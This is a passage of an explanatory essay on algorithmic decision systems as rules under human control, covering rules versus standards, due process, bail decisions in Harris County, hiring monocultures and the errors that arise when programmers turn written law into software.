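# Algorithmic decision systems as rules under human control: accountability, oversight and when to automate

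## Rules, discretion and automated decisions

An algorithmic decision system is software that a public body or a company uses to make decisions about individual people, or to help its staff make them. Governments use such systems to work out who receives a benefit and which visa applicants need a closer look. Lenders use them to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen out job applicants, and courts to inform decisions on bail. Some of this software applies rules that officials wrote long before automation, and some applies rules that a statistical procedure extracted from records of past cases.

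People disagree about how much algorithmic decision systems differ from other rules. Some think such a system is a rule like any other, and that legislatures, courts and managers should control it as they control other rules. Others think a rule changes when a machine applies it, because this removes the official who might have noticed that something was wrong and with whom the applicant could have argued. Lawyers, sociologists and programmers use the central terms of this dispute differently, so they need to be defined.

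### Algorithm, rule, standard and discretion

Suppose a city pays a heating allowance to every household with an income below £1,500 a month. An official may also pay it to a household above the limit if refusal would cause "undue hardship".

The income limit is a rule, a general instruction that fixes in advance which facts lead to which decision. An official needs only the household's income to apply it. The hardship clause is a standard, an instruction that names a goal or value and leaves its application to judgment in each case. For example, a household might have £1,520 a month and a member on home dialysis, whose machine raises the electricity bill. The words "undue hardship" don't settle whether this household qualifies, so the official has to decide.

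Her freedom to do so is discretion, the freedom of the person deciding to weigh facts the rule does not mention or to depart from the rule. Discretion and standards usually go together, but one can exist without the other. If the head of the office issued a memorandum under which only three months of unpaid bills count as hardship, the official would lose most of her discretion even though the clause itself had not changed.

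The income limit and the hardship clause are both parts of a decision procedure, the whole arrangement that turns facts about a case into a decision. The procedure also includes the application form, the clerk who types in the figures from the payslips, any software, the official who reads the hardship claims, and the tribunal that hears appeals. Mechanisation means using a machine instead of people to apply such a procedure or, in nearly every case, only part of it.

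An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that anyone can carry out without using judgment. Logicians call this an effective method. Under the philosopher Jack Copeland's conditions, quoted in *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*, such a method must produce its result in a finite number of steps, be something a human being could carry out with only paper and pencil, and demand no insight or ingenuity from that person. So an algorithm does not need a computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a human calculator who follows fixed rules out of a book and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail", and presented the digital computer as a machine for doing whatever such a person could do. Conversely, a person can work through the program of a Turing machine, Turing's abstract model of a computer, without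 any intuition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*.

Turing's clerk is an official with no discretion. He can apply the income limit if someone has told him what counts as income, over which period, and whether to include a lodger's rent. He cannot apply the hardship clause, because it requires judgment he is not allowed to use. Before a computer can apply that clause, someone must find a procedure to replace an official's judgment.

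### What a rule costs and what a standard costs

Legal scholarship usually gives an economic reason for a city to write one half of its scheme as a rule and the other half as a standard, which comes from the law professor Louis Kaplow. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges their conduct afterwards. To set the income limit, the city has to study household budgets and fuel prices and debate the figure before the first application arrives. It can write "undue hardship" quickly, but an official then has to gather facts and weigh them for every hardship claim.

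Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs £90,000 to draft and £5 to apply to each case, while a standard costs £10,000 to draft and £45 to apply. The rule costs £80,000 more at the start and saves £40 a case, so the two cost the same at 2,000 cases. In general, a rule is cheaper when the number of cases exceeds the extra drafting cost divided by the saving per case. This favours a rule for income, which is a question in every application, and a standard for rare circumstances such as home dialysis, because nobody could list them all in advance.

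Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to adjust their behaviour to a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to them. A woman who earns £1,480 can see that an extra shift will take her over the limit, but she cannot know whether an official will later find hardship, because what counts as hardship is settled only when somebody decides her case.

The drawback is that rules misclassify some cases. A £1,500 limit gives the allowance to a student whose parents would have willingly paid the bill (the rule is overinclusive) and denies it to the household with the dialysis machine (it is underinclusive). Kaplow separated the question of whether a law gets its content before or after people act from the question of how much detail it contains, so a rule need not be crude, nor a standard subtle. The city could replace "undue hardship" with a schedule of sixty medical and family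 circumstances, each with its own income limit, and the result would still be a rule, though a very complicated one.

Software changes this calculation by making a rule with sixty conditions about as easy to apply as a rule with one. Deciding on the conditions still takes at least as much work as before, because somebody has to make every term exact. Agencies with computers are therefore likely to write more rules, and longer ones. Whether they make better decisions depends on the errors, which the calculation above leaves out.

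### Why offices adopted written rules, and then hearings

Offices ran on rules well before they had computers. The sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society*, gave the classic description of the modern office, in government and private firms alike. Its staff work from written files and follow general rules, and their expertise lies in having learned those rules. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one through a regulated procedure. An agency with authority over a matter may regulate it only through general rules, not by a separate command for each case. Weber contrasted this with rule by personal privilege, where a lord grants individual favours to those who please him.

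Weber explained the spread of such offices largely on technical grounds. They were faster, more precise and often cheaper than the alternatives, and he compared their advantage to that of machines over hand production. Businesses also wanted the state's decisions to be predictable. There was a political cause too, since people who demand equality before the law and protection from arbitrary power are in effect demanding impersonal administration. Weber saw that the same people would turn against it when an individual case seemed to deserve better. The heating allowance is a compromise between those two demands, combining a general income limit with a hardship clause for individual cases.

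The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also treats bureaucracy as a defence against arbitrary decisions. It borrows a distinction between two meanings of "arbitrary" from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision may be arbitrary because the office treats like cases differently, depending on the day or the official. It may also be arbitrary because nobody has a good reason for the criterion, even if the office applies it consistently, as when a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. A written rule helps with inconsistency, but it does not supply a good reason for the criterion.

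Written rules also do not fully constrain the officials who apply them. Officials get facts wrong, and they apply the right rule to the wrong person. Procedural protections such as notice, stated reasons, hearings and appeals exist for this reason, and they make an office accountable to someone outside it. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, quoted by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues that institutions demand reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". She is replying to a defence sometimes made of opaque software, that human minds are opaque as well. The opacity of officials was the original reason for the safeguards, so it can hardly excuse a machine from them.

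A lawsuit over welfare payments in New York in the late 1960s shows what the safeguards were for. When the plaintiffs sued, neither the state nor the city had to give recipients any notice or hearing before cutting off aid. The city then introduced a procedure in which a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with her and took it to a supervisor, who sent her a letter with reasons. She had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could send in a written statement, but she could not appear before that official. She could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

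A sound rule can produce a wrong decision when it is applied to circumstances it doesn't cover or when the facts are wrong, as the cases of two of the plaintiffs illustrate. Altagracia Guzman faced losing her payments for failing to help the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy did not apply to circumstances like hers. Juan DeJesus lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, but he maintained that he did not use drugs.

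The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), held that the city's procedure fell short of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the state. A recipient was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped, with timely notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question hostile witnesses, and a lawyer if she could find one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. Letters were not enough because many recipients could not write effectively, and the caseworker could not safely speak for them because the caseworker had usually collected the evidence against them.

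The city's welfare commissioner objected that stopping payment first and holding hearings later saved money and staff time, because most recipients accepted termination without a challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded that hearings would cost money and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It gave more weight to the harm to eligible people, who would lose the means to live while they waited. Justice Hugo Black dissented. He wrote that the government would now have to keep paying people to whom it owed nothing, including outright frauds, and that the majority had relied on its own sense of fairness, with no support in the words of the Constitution. The disagreement over cost continues, and the promise of cheaper administration is one of the main reasons for automating benefits.

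### Three kinds of automation

Software can automate an agency's decisions in three ways, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish by where the rule comes from.

In the simplest kind of automated decision, people write the rule and programmers translate it into software, producing a coded rule. Many government agencies determine eligibility for benefits this way, using policies that already existed on paper. The city's income limit would become a line or two of code, without any machine learning (software that derives its own rules from examples).

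In the next kind, software learns to copy decisions that people have made by informal judgment. In essay grading, the standard example, developers train a model on essays that teachers have already marked so that it gives similar marks to new ones. The city could do the same for hardship by training a model on several thousand past claims and the officials' verdicts. Expert systems, an older technique, relied on writing down experts' reasoning explicitly, and they failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reason. Copying decisions avoids that difficulty, but the model may reach most of the same answers in a quite different way. A model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may match teachers' marks fairly well, because better essays tend to have it, without checking whether an essay makes sense. If the officials were prejudiced, a model trained on their verdicts may also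 reproduce that prejudice.

In the remaining kind, those in charge choose an outcome they care about instead of starting from a written policy or past judgments. The software then works out from data which facts predict that outcome and how much weight each should have. A lender can use past borrowers' repayment histories to derive a rule for granting credit to new applicants. The city might predict which households will have their electricity cut off within a year, and pay the allowance to those at highest predicted risk. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this predictive optimization. The computer has taken over the work of devising the rule, so staff could still apply it by hand with a printed scorecard.

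Copying and prediction both produce learned rules, and the two can overlap. If the city's only record of hardship is a column in which officials entered "yes" or "no", a model built to predict hardship actually predicts what officials would enter. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that many supposedly objective predictions are of this type.

A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent or because it lacks a good reason. A coded rule makes decisions consistent, and a system that copies past judgments more or less does too, because it smooths out differences between officials. Neither supplies a good reason for its criteria if the original policy or judgments lacked one. A predictive system does supply a reason, since it counts a fact only so far as the fact helps to forecast the outcome, but that reason is only as good as the choice of outcome.

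### Full automation and decision support

How much of the decision procedure the software takes over is separate from where its rule came from. In full automation, the output takes effect without anyone looking at it. In decision support, a person still decides, but the software's contribution can range from slight to overwhelming. The city's software might only add up a household's income, it might recommend refusal and wait for an official to click "confirm", or it might send the letter itself.

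Real programmes cover the whole range of automation. *Bureaucracy*, by Raso and Adelmant, describes how Norway pays child benefit with no caseworker or application form. Software finds the families in government databases and issues the money. For Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, software calculates each monthly payment from wage data that employers send to the tax office, but claimants still have an interview with a caseworker. Canada has used software to sort tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens. The software approves applicants with low-risk characteristics and flags the others for human officials to examine, so it fully automates some decisions and supports officials in making the rest.

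That last case shows that human involvement is not always welcome. According to Raso and Adelmant, a British claimant may struggle to reach an official and regard it as a privilege when she does, whereas for the visa applicant an official's attention is a sign of trouble. They also doubt that automation removes people from bureaucracy. In their account, it moves work to the claimant who fills in the online form, the employer whose late or mistaken wage report can suspend a payment, and the designer who chose the options on the screen. Even where software calculates the benefit and writes the letter, the result depends on how a caseworker described the applicant when entering the data. Some of the work may also come later. Nobody in Norway has to prove eligibility before the money arrives, but under automatic payment schemes generally, a person whose records later look suspicious may have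 to prove that she owes nothing, often without learning what raised the suspicion.

The city faces four questions, as does any government or company in its position. What changes when a machine replaces an official and applies the income limit, or some substitute for the hardship clause? Who should control the system's design, now that programmers, suppliers and old case files all affect the result? Which checks can the city build in, and how well do they work? Which of its decisions should it automate?

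## Is an algorithm just another rule?

Institutions already decide by procedure. People who see an algorithm as just another rule argue that a procedure is an algorithm whether a clerk or a computer carries it out. They conclude that software should face the controls that rules already face, such as debate before adoption, publication and appeal, and that there is no reason to regulate it more strictly than a clerk.

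In *Inventing a democratic vocabulary to free us from the tyranny of experts*, Tom Forth, who has worked on software prototypes for British local government, writes that algorithmic decision-making is "just another name for a rules-based system" and that people mostly like such systems. Written planning rules stop a councillor from giving permission to a drinking companion or to a developer who paid a bribe. When a council assigns school places by a written policy, parents can appeal by arguing that it misapplied the policy, but they have nothing to challenge if a school picks children by an unstated method. Councils allocate social housing by points for family size, age, housing need, local connections and time on the waiting list. Forth thinks that almost nobody understands the points correctly, but that people accept them because they want rules rather than officials to decide who gets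 an advantage.

Forth complains about decisions that have no such rule behind them. Some British households have their bins emptied every week and others every fortnight. People chose those schedules, but residents don't know how. A published algorithm would at least give residents something to argue about, so he opposes regulating automated decisions more strictly than human ones. He also expects cheap data and software to let towns question decisions that only national government could once afford to analyse.

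Forth's examples support a narrower conclusion. Planning rules and school admissions policies are accountable because elected politicians helped make them, anyone can read them, and someone hears appeals. A rule can lack all of these features. Forth mentions the secret algorithms that set British train fares. He thinks people mostly tolerate them, but he would like them made public. A council that ranked housing applicants by a secret score would still be using a rule, but the applicants would be no better off than under the councillor who favoured friends.

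Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, extend the argument to officials who have no written rule in front of them. They argue that government already runs on "human algorithms", meaning both the brain's neural networks and the legislative, judicial and administrative procedures through which people decide together. People forget things, get tired and hold prejudices, and in groups they talk each other into mistakes. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, the same authors' article in The Regulatory Review, adds that working memory can handle only a few variables at a time. It also cites the US tax agency's estimate, in early 2022, of a backlog of up to 35 million returns. Agencies should therefore compare software with these existing processes, not with perfection, and do so case by case.

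The comparison is sensible, but it uses the word "algorithm" too broadly. An algorithm in the strict sense leaves nothing to judgment. The income limit for the heating allowance fits that definition, but a benefits hearing doesn't, because its procedure guarantees the recipient notice and a chance to speak and question witnesses but leaves the outcome to the person presiding. An official's neurons may carry out a computation when she decides whether a dialysis machine makes for "undue hardship", but nobody can write down the instructions they follow, so a council cannot debate, publish or amend them. Calling her judgment an algorithm therefore does not let the council control it as a rule.

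A weaker claim might still be true. Officials with discretion might use it so consistently that a short rule would describe what they do.

### Bail in Harris County

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has run its bail system both by rule and by standard. Until 2019 it set bail for minor offences from a written schedule that started at $500 and rose in $500 steps depending on the charges and the person's criminal record. Hearings typically lasted a minute or two, and magistrates nearly always followed the schedule. Most people could not pay. A federal lawsuit ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. No computer applied the schedule, but lawyers could challenge it as a rule and get it replaced. Forth would want people to treat any algorithm the same way.

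Under the decree, the county promptly releases most people arrested for minor offences, without a hearing. Cases in six categories, including domestic violence and arrest while on pretrial release, go before a magistrate. She may demand money for release only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence that the person might flee or endanger the public. This test is a standard, which gives her considerable discretion.

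In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 of these decisions, made by 21 magistrates between 2020 and early 2025. For each magistrate, they fitted decision trees to predict whether the magistrate granted a personal bond, which means release on a promise to return, with no money paid in advance. These trees are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases, with at most five questions on any path. Many different trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well, so they collected all those that came close to the best one.

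The best tree matched between 60% and 99% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. In about 18% of all cases, no good tree matched the magistrate's decision, and this share ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an explanation each time. Someone had filled in the form wrongly, the magistrate knew about events outside the county that the data lacked, or she relied on details that no database field recorded. The researchers then removed all the cases that no good tree had matched and fitted new trees to the rest. These matched between 75% and 100% of decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

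Part of the rise in accuracy comes from the method, which discards cases that the trees get wrong. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule of always refusing would have a raw accuracy of 82.5%. The trees do better than that rule when accuracy is averaged over grants and refusals. The researchers gave the two outcomes equal weight when fitting the trees, and the averaged accuracy was close to the raw figure. One magistrate's tree, for example, had a raw accuracy of 92% and an averaged accuracy of 93%.

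Manchanda and colleagues treat the unexplained cases as noise, which is fair for wrongly completed forms, but one pair of cases shows magistrates using the discretion that a standard requires. Both defendants were charged with the same family assault offence. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and he got a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and he did not get one. The database recorded the same offence for both men, but the decision depended on how violent each had been. The researchers do not report how many cases each explanation covers, so the share of the 18% that reflects discretion rather than bad paperwork is unknown.

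They also tested consistency by matching similar cases. A magistrate made the same decision in two similar cases of her own about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. The researchers call 55% close to random guessing, but that depends on the mix of outcomes. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of cases at random would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), not 50%, and the researchers do not mention balancing grants and refusals in this test. Caseloads also differed somewhat between magistrates. The gap between 76% and 55% is therefore more informative than either number alone. Other results also suggest that magistrates differ from one another. For instance, the trees fitted to one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

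The study gives good support to the claim that people with discretion often decide in simple patterns, and fair support to the claim that each person has their own pattern. The second finding supports a common rule, since a defendant's freedom should not depend on who is on duty. But a tree that reproduces a magistrate's decisions need not describe her reasoning, just as a model can match teachers' marks by rewarding long words. The study does not show whether the decisions were good, because it did not track what defendants did after release. It also does not support replacing the hearing with a tree, and the researchers expressly do not propose this. They want people there for cases where the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual, and they found that the trees fail in nearly one case in five.

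### Replacing an office and replacing a mind

Much of the case for "human algorithms" rests on flaws in how individuals make decisions. But in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that software seldom replaces one person's judgment. Institutions usually make decisions on hiring, credit and university admission through formal rules and several people with set roles. A bank that automates lending therefore replaces a loan officer's fallible judgment, but it may also remove an applicant's chance to tell the officer about a mistake in her credit file, if the online form has no space for it.

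This is a good objection to comparing software with a brain, but much of Coglianese and Lai's position still holds, because they count institutional procedures as human algorithms too. In one way the objection even helps Forth, because if software takes over the work of an office, the controls on offices ought to apply to it. But those controls may no longer work. A right to be heard, for example, is only useful if someone who can change the decision is listening. That an algorithm is just another rule is a reason to apply the old controls to software, but it doesn't show that they will still work.

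### Revising a rule when a new case arrives

Another objection is that people can reinterpret a rule when it fits a case badly. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) builds on the work of Michael Lipsky, who argued that police officers, teachers and other "street-level bureaucrats" make policy through their everyday decisions. If the police never ticket drivers who are slightly over the limit, the real speed limit is higher than the posted one. When an official meets an unforeseen case, she can reconsider what the rule is for and adjust her understanding of it before she decides. The software that the paper describes applies the boundary it already has, and its designers can move that boundary only afterwards, usually because somebody has complained.

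Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the treatment of their breastfeeding photographs, the company changed its policy to allow them. Its moderators then came across cases the new policy did not settle, such as pictures in which the baby wasn't eating, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They argued about each kind of picture and worked out what the exception was for. An image classifier trained before these cases arose would simply have labelled each picture as nudity or not, possibly with great confidence.

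Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a worse case, from a system that decided who should receive a state-funded caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. The answer was true, but anybody deciding the case by hand could have seen that it defeated the purpose of the question.

Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that this kind of flexibility has drawbacks. An official who can make exceptions to a rule for good reasons can also make them out of prejudice, and exceptions tend to go to people who ask for them, which women do less often than men. Anyone who prefers Forth's planning rules to the councillor's discretion has decided that these drawbacks are too serious in planning.

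The theory also applies only where software decides alone. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, and argue that automation usually moves discretion elsewhere rather than removing it. They draw on Michel Crozier's study of a French state industrial monopoly whose rules tried to govern everything workers did. The rules could not govern breakdowns. Only the maintenance crews knew how to repair the machines, so they gained a great deal of power over the factory while appearing to follow its rules. Similarly, if the city automated its income limit, there would still be discretion wherever the program needed a person, such as the clerk who decides whether a lodger's rent counts as income. Her power would be easy to overlook, because the letter to the household would show only a calculation.

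Language models have since weakened the contrast between officials and software. Alkhatib and Bernstein were writing about classifiers with a fixed boundary between two answers. A current language model can take the hardship clause, a statement of its purpose and a letter about a home dialysis machine, and reason about how the clause applies before it answers, even when nobody listed that circumstance in advance. Officials and language models still differ in how a new interpretation carries over to later cases. An official who decides that dialysis counts as hardship remembers the decision, and her colleagues hear about it, so the office develops an informal, patchy system of precedent without trying. A language model carries nothing from one application to the next unless someone records the earlier decision and supplies it again, so the city would have to build a system of precedent deliberately.

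### Moral judgment

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the inference that machines will decide better because people decide badly. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way. Machines process what someone can quantify, so their decisions leave out the rest. Machines also lack emotions, which Solove and Matsumi, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, regard as part of ethical reasoning because people recognize what is important through their feelings. Finally, machines cope poorly with conflicting aims. A university may want consistent admissions but also a few exceptions for unusual applicants and a balanced class overall, and Solove and Matsumi think machines struggle when told to be inconsistent.

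This is still accurate for scoring formulas, but no longer for machines in general. Language models can read letters and testimony as readily as numbers, so software can now consider circumstances that nobody has converted into numbers. These models can also weigh competing values in a particular case and explain how they did so. Asked about the household that is £20 over the limit, a current model can discuss the electricity bill, the narrow margin and fairness to other households just above the line. The city could test how well the model weighs these by comparing its answers with those of experienced officials. Better performance would never answer the objection that the model feels nothing while it does this, but that objection concerns who ought to make such decisions rather than how good the decisions are.

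That version of the objection holds up better, and Solove and Matsumi give an example that supports it. A program can predict whether an offender will commit another crime, but it cannot settle how much that prediction should count towards the sentence, because the answer depends on what punishment is for. A language model could write a competent essay on the question, but nobody has authorised it to choose. A Harris County magistrate may choose, within limits, because the law gives her that power and an elected judge can revisit her ruling on the next business day. Similarly, the coded rule that checks incomes against £1,500 needs no moral judgment, provided that somebody with authority chose the figure.

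Solove and Matsumi also argue that human bias, because it is inconsistent, does less harm than the same bias applied to everyone by a machine. This argument holds however capable the machine is.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 10,000 people each apply to 100 offices and qualify at every one. In one world, each office has its own official, who wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, independently of the other officials. In the other, all the offices run one program, which wrongly refuses the same 5% of people at every office.

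| | 100 independent officials | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | about 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People wrongly refused at least once | about 9,940 | 500 |
| People refused by both of the first two offices they try | about 25 | 500 |
| People refused everywhere | none | 500 |

The program and the officials have the same error rate, so by that measure the program is no different from another official. But the officials' errors are spread thinly over nearly everyone, while the program wrongly refuses the same 500 people 100 times each and makes no errors with anyone else.

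Creel and Hellman, who distinguished the two meanings of "arbitrary", think the moral problem is this concentration. They argue that an employer does not generally wrong applicants just by rejecting them for a silly reason, because employers do not owe applicants a selection method that serves the employers' own interests well. But when many employers rely on the same program, the people it rejects lose access to a whole field of work. A harm that large needs a justification, and even a criterion that serves the employers' interests may not be enough to justify it, let alone a silly one. To keep the same people from being rejected everywhere, Creel and Hellman would stop one company's algorithm from dominating a sector, or have the software choose at random among several models that are about equally accurate.

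Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared program does not leave more people without work. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however the firms rank them. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the first firm's runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. In their example with two firms and three candidates, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if each firm has its own, so her chance of missing out is one third either way.

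The reply works because the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, using a variety of algorithms would leave fewer people out. They reasonably set this case aside for hiring, because it assumes extra jobs. But many government decisions do use thresholds. A household with an income below £1,500 is entitled to the heating allowance however many others apply, and there is no quota on how many defendants a magistrate can release on personal bonds. In such cases, wrongly refusing one person does not free a place for someone else, so Creel and Hellman's concern still applies.

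Evidence from actual hiring suggests that shared software produces repeated rejection, though much less than in the table. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with models from one company, pymetrics, that scored people on how they played online games. Among those who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. When the researchers ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they had in reality, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

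Part of this pattern may reflect weak applicants, whom separate human recruiters would also have repeatedly rejected. To show that the pattern is distinctive, Bommasani and colleagues compare it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and repeated rejection occurred about as often as chance predicts. But those researchers made their applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because there were few weak candidates for everyone to reject. The hiring study also did not test whether the games predict good work, so it is unclear how many of the rejections were mistakes.

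A program gives the same answer when an investigator runs it again, so its errors are easier to find. An investigator can also run real applicants through hundreds of models, but nobody could ask 495 recruiters to judge the same thousand people and expect them to do it exactly as they would at work. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to trace when outcomes depend on a single ranking. Once someone has found the fault, one correction can help all 500 people in the right-hand column, whereas no single correction would fix the errors of 100 officials who each err at random.

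Until someone finds the fault, those 500 people depend on reaching a decision-maker who does not share it. A household seeking the heating allowance cannot apply to another city, so its only recourse is an appeal. Suppose the program wrongly refuses one qualified household in 20, and all of those households appeal. If an official hears the appeals and errs just as often, but independently of the program, one qualified household in 400 is wrongly refused both times. If the city instead reruns the program on the same data, the figure stays at one in 20.

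## What happens when a written rule becomes software

A program needs an instruction for every case it might receive. A written rule seldom supplies them all, so whoever writes the program has to supply the rest. Coded rules may therefore be a riskier kind of automation than they seem, because programmers do more than translate what officials have already written. If they introduce an error, the program repeats it in every similar case.

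### From a sentence to a program

A programmer coding the heating allowance's income limit of £1,500 a month has to decide what "a month" means. Suppose a household's only income is a weekly wage of £350. If she adds up the pay in each calendar month, the household earns £1,400 in a month with four paydays and £1,750 in a month with five, so it qualifies in eight months of a typical year. If she treats a month as four weeks, it always qualifies. If she divides its annual income by twelve, its monthly income is about £1,517 and it never qualifies. All three interpretations are reasonable, and the council may never have considered which one it meant.

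A clerk who has to interpret an unclear rule has a real household in front of her and a supervisor to ask. A programmer chooses one interpretation for everybody, perhaps without noticing it. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes this problem in a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Computers enforce the regulation automatically, but its text is often unclear, so programmers rather than legislators end up deciding what is legal.

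The program also needs data fields, and people can only give the answers that the fields allow. *Technological Due Process* (Danielle Citron, 2008) describes an online form that Florida used for welfare applications. In 2005 its menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. There was no other way to apply, so even the state's own staff could not bypass the menu. Fields can also introduce categories that are not in the written policy. Colorado's benefits software asked staff whether some food stamp applicants were "beggars", a term found in neither federal nor state policy.

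A written rule can also leave gaps, such as how to treat a loss. Suppose one member of a household earns £1,700 in a month and another, who is self-employed, loses £300. The household qualifies if the program subtracts the loss, leaving £1,400, but not if it counts the loss as zero, leaving £1,700. Tax forms often settle this with an instruction to enter zero when a result is negative, but a programmer can miss it. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found such an omission in a program that supplied the answer key for a test of language models. In one case the program carried forward minus $1,090 instead of zero, and so calculated a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703. Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the test's 300 answers.

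Some thresholds, like the £1,500, are in the written rule, but software usually needs others. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Somebody has to choose that number for the camera, whereas a police officer at the roadside gives drivers some leeway without having to choose one.

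Exceptions are the easiest part of a written rule to lose when it becomes software. American law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. Citron warns that a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the rest. A designer can also keep an exception but make people ask for it. Citron describes software that processes bills from doctors and hospitals for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. If a provider bills for twelve services and the policy normally covers ten, the software pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justify the other two. The provider can ask for a review, but this only helps providers who know about the exception and think the money is worth the trouble.

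### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers can turn the same rule into very different software even when the rule only compares two numbers, as a speed limit does. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data, along with the speed limits on the route, to 52 programmers. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*.

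Suppose the speed limit is 50 mph and a sensor records ten speeds in a row: 49, 51, 52, 53, 50, 51, 49, 56, 57 and 49.

| What the programmer decides to ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 | 6 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 50 | 3 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55, to allow a tolerance of 5 mph | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 60, to allow a tolerance of 10 mph | 0 |

Ticketing every reading also makes the penalty depend on the equipment. If the sensor took readings twice as often, the driver would get about twelve tickets for the same journey. Legislators who wrote speeding laws did not need to define what counted as a single offence, because an officer with a speed gun could not follow a car second by second.

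Shay and colleagues told one group of programmers to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. A third group received a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had both checked, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Some programmers, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the disagreement between programs but did not remove it.

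The full range of results overstates how much programmers disagree when given the same instructions, since some were told to be strict and others to be sensible. The programmers were also computer science students with no legal training. The group with the specification is the best guide to what a careful agency could expect, and the differences that remained among its programs are more informative than the extremes.

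The commute also included hills, where the car went over the limit even with cruise control set to it. A program with no tolerance would have ticketed a driver who was trying to obey. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers, they said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, though one would have agreed if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

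Police tolerate some driving above the posted speed limit, so a program that enforces the limit exactly makes the law stricter. Hartzog and the same three colleagues later argued that a government that automates one part of law enforcement should deliberately keep human judgment and some inefficiency in another part, rather than fix the amount of leniency in advance. The alternative is to publish a tolerance of, say, 5 mph over a 50 mph limit. Drivers would probably treat 55 as the new limit, but voters could at least see the number and argue about it.

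### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy statute

People who accept that translating law into code causes errors often recommend automating only laws with a definite meaning and putting a lawyer on the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested both remedies in *Code-ifying the Law*. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code listing debts that a person must still pay after bankruptcy. The excerpt covered debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, domestic support such as child support and alimony, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". Each team had to build a web tool that asked a debtor questions and predicted whether the excerpt applied to her. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Every team finished before the five-hour limit.

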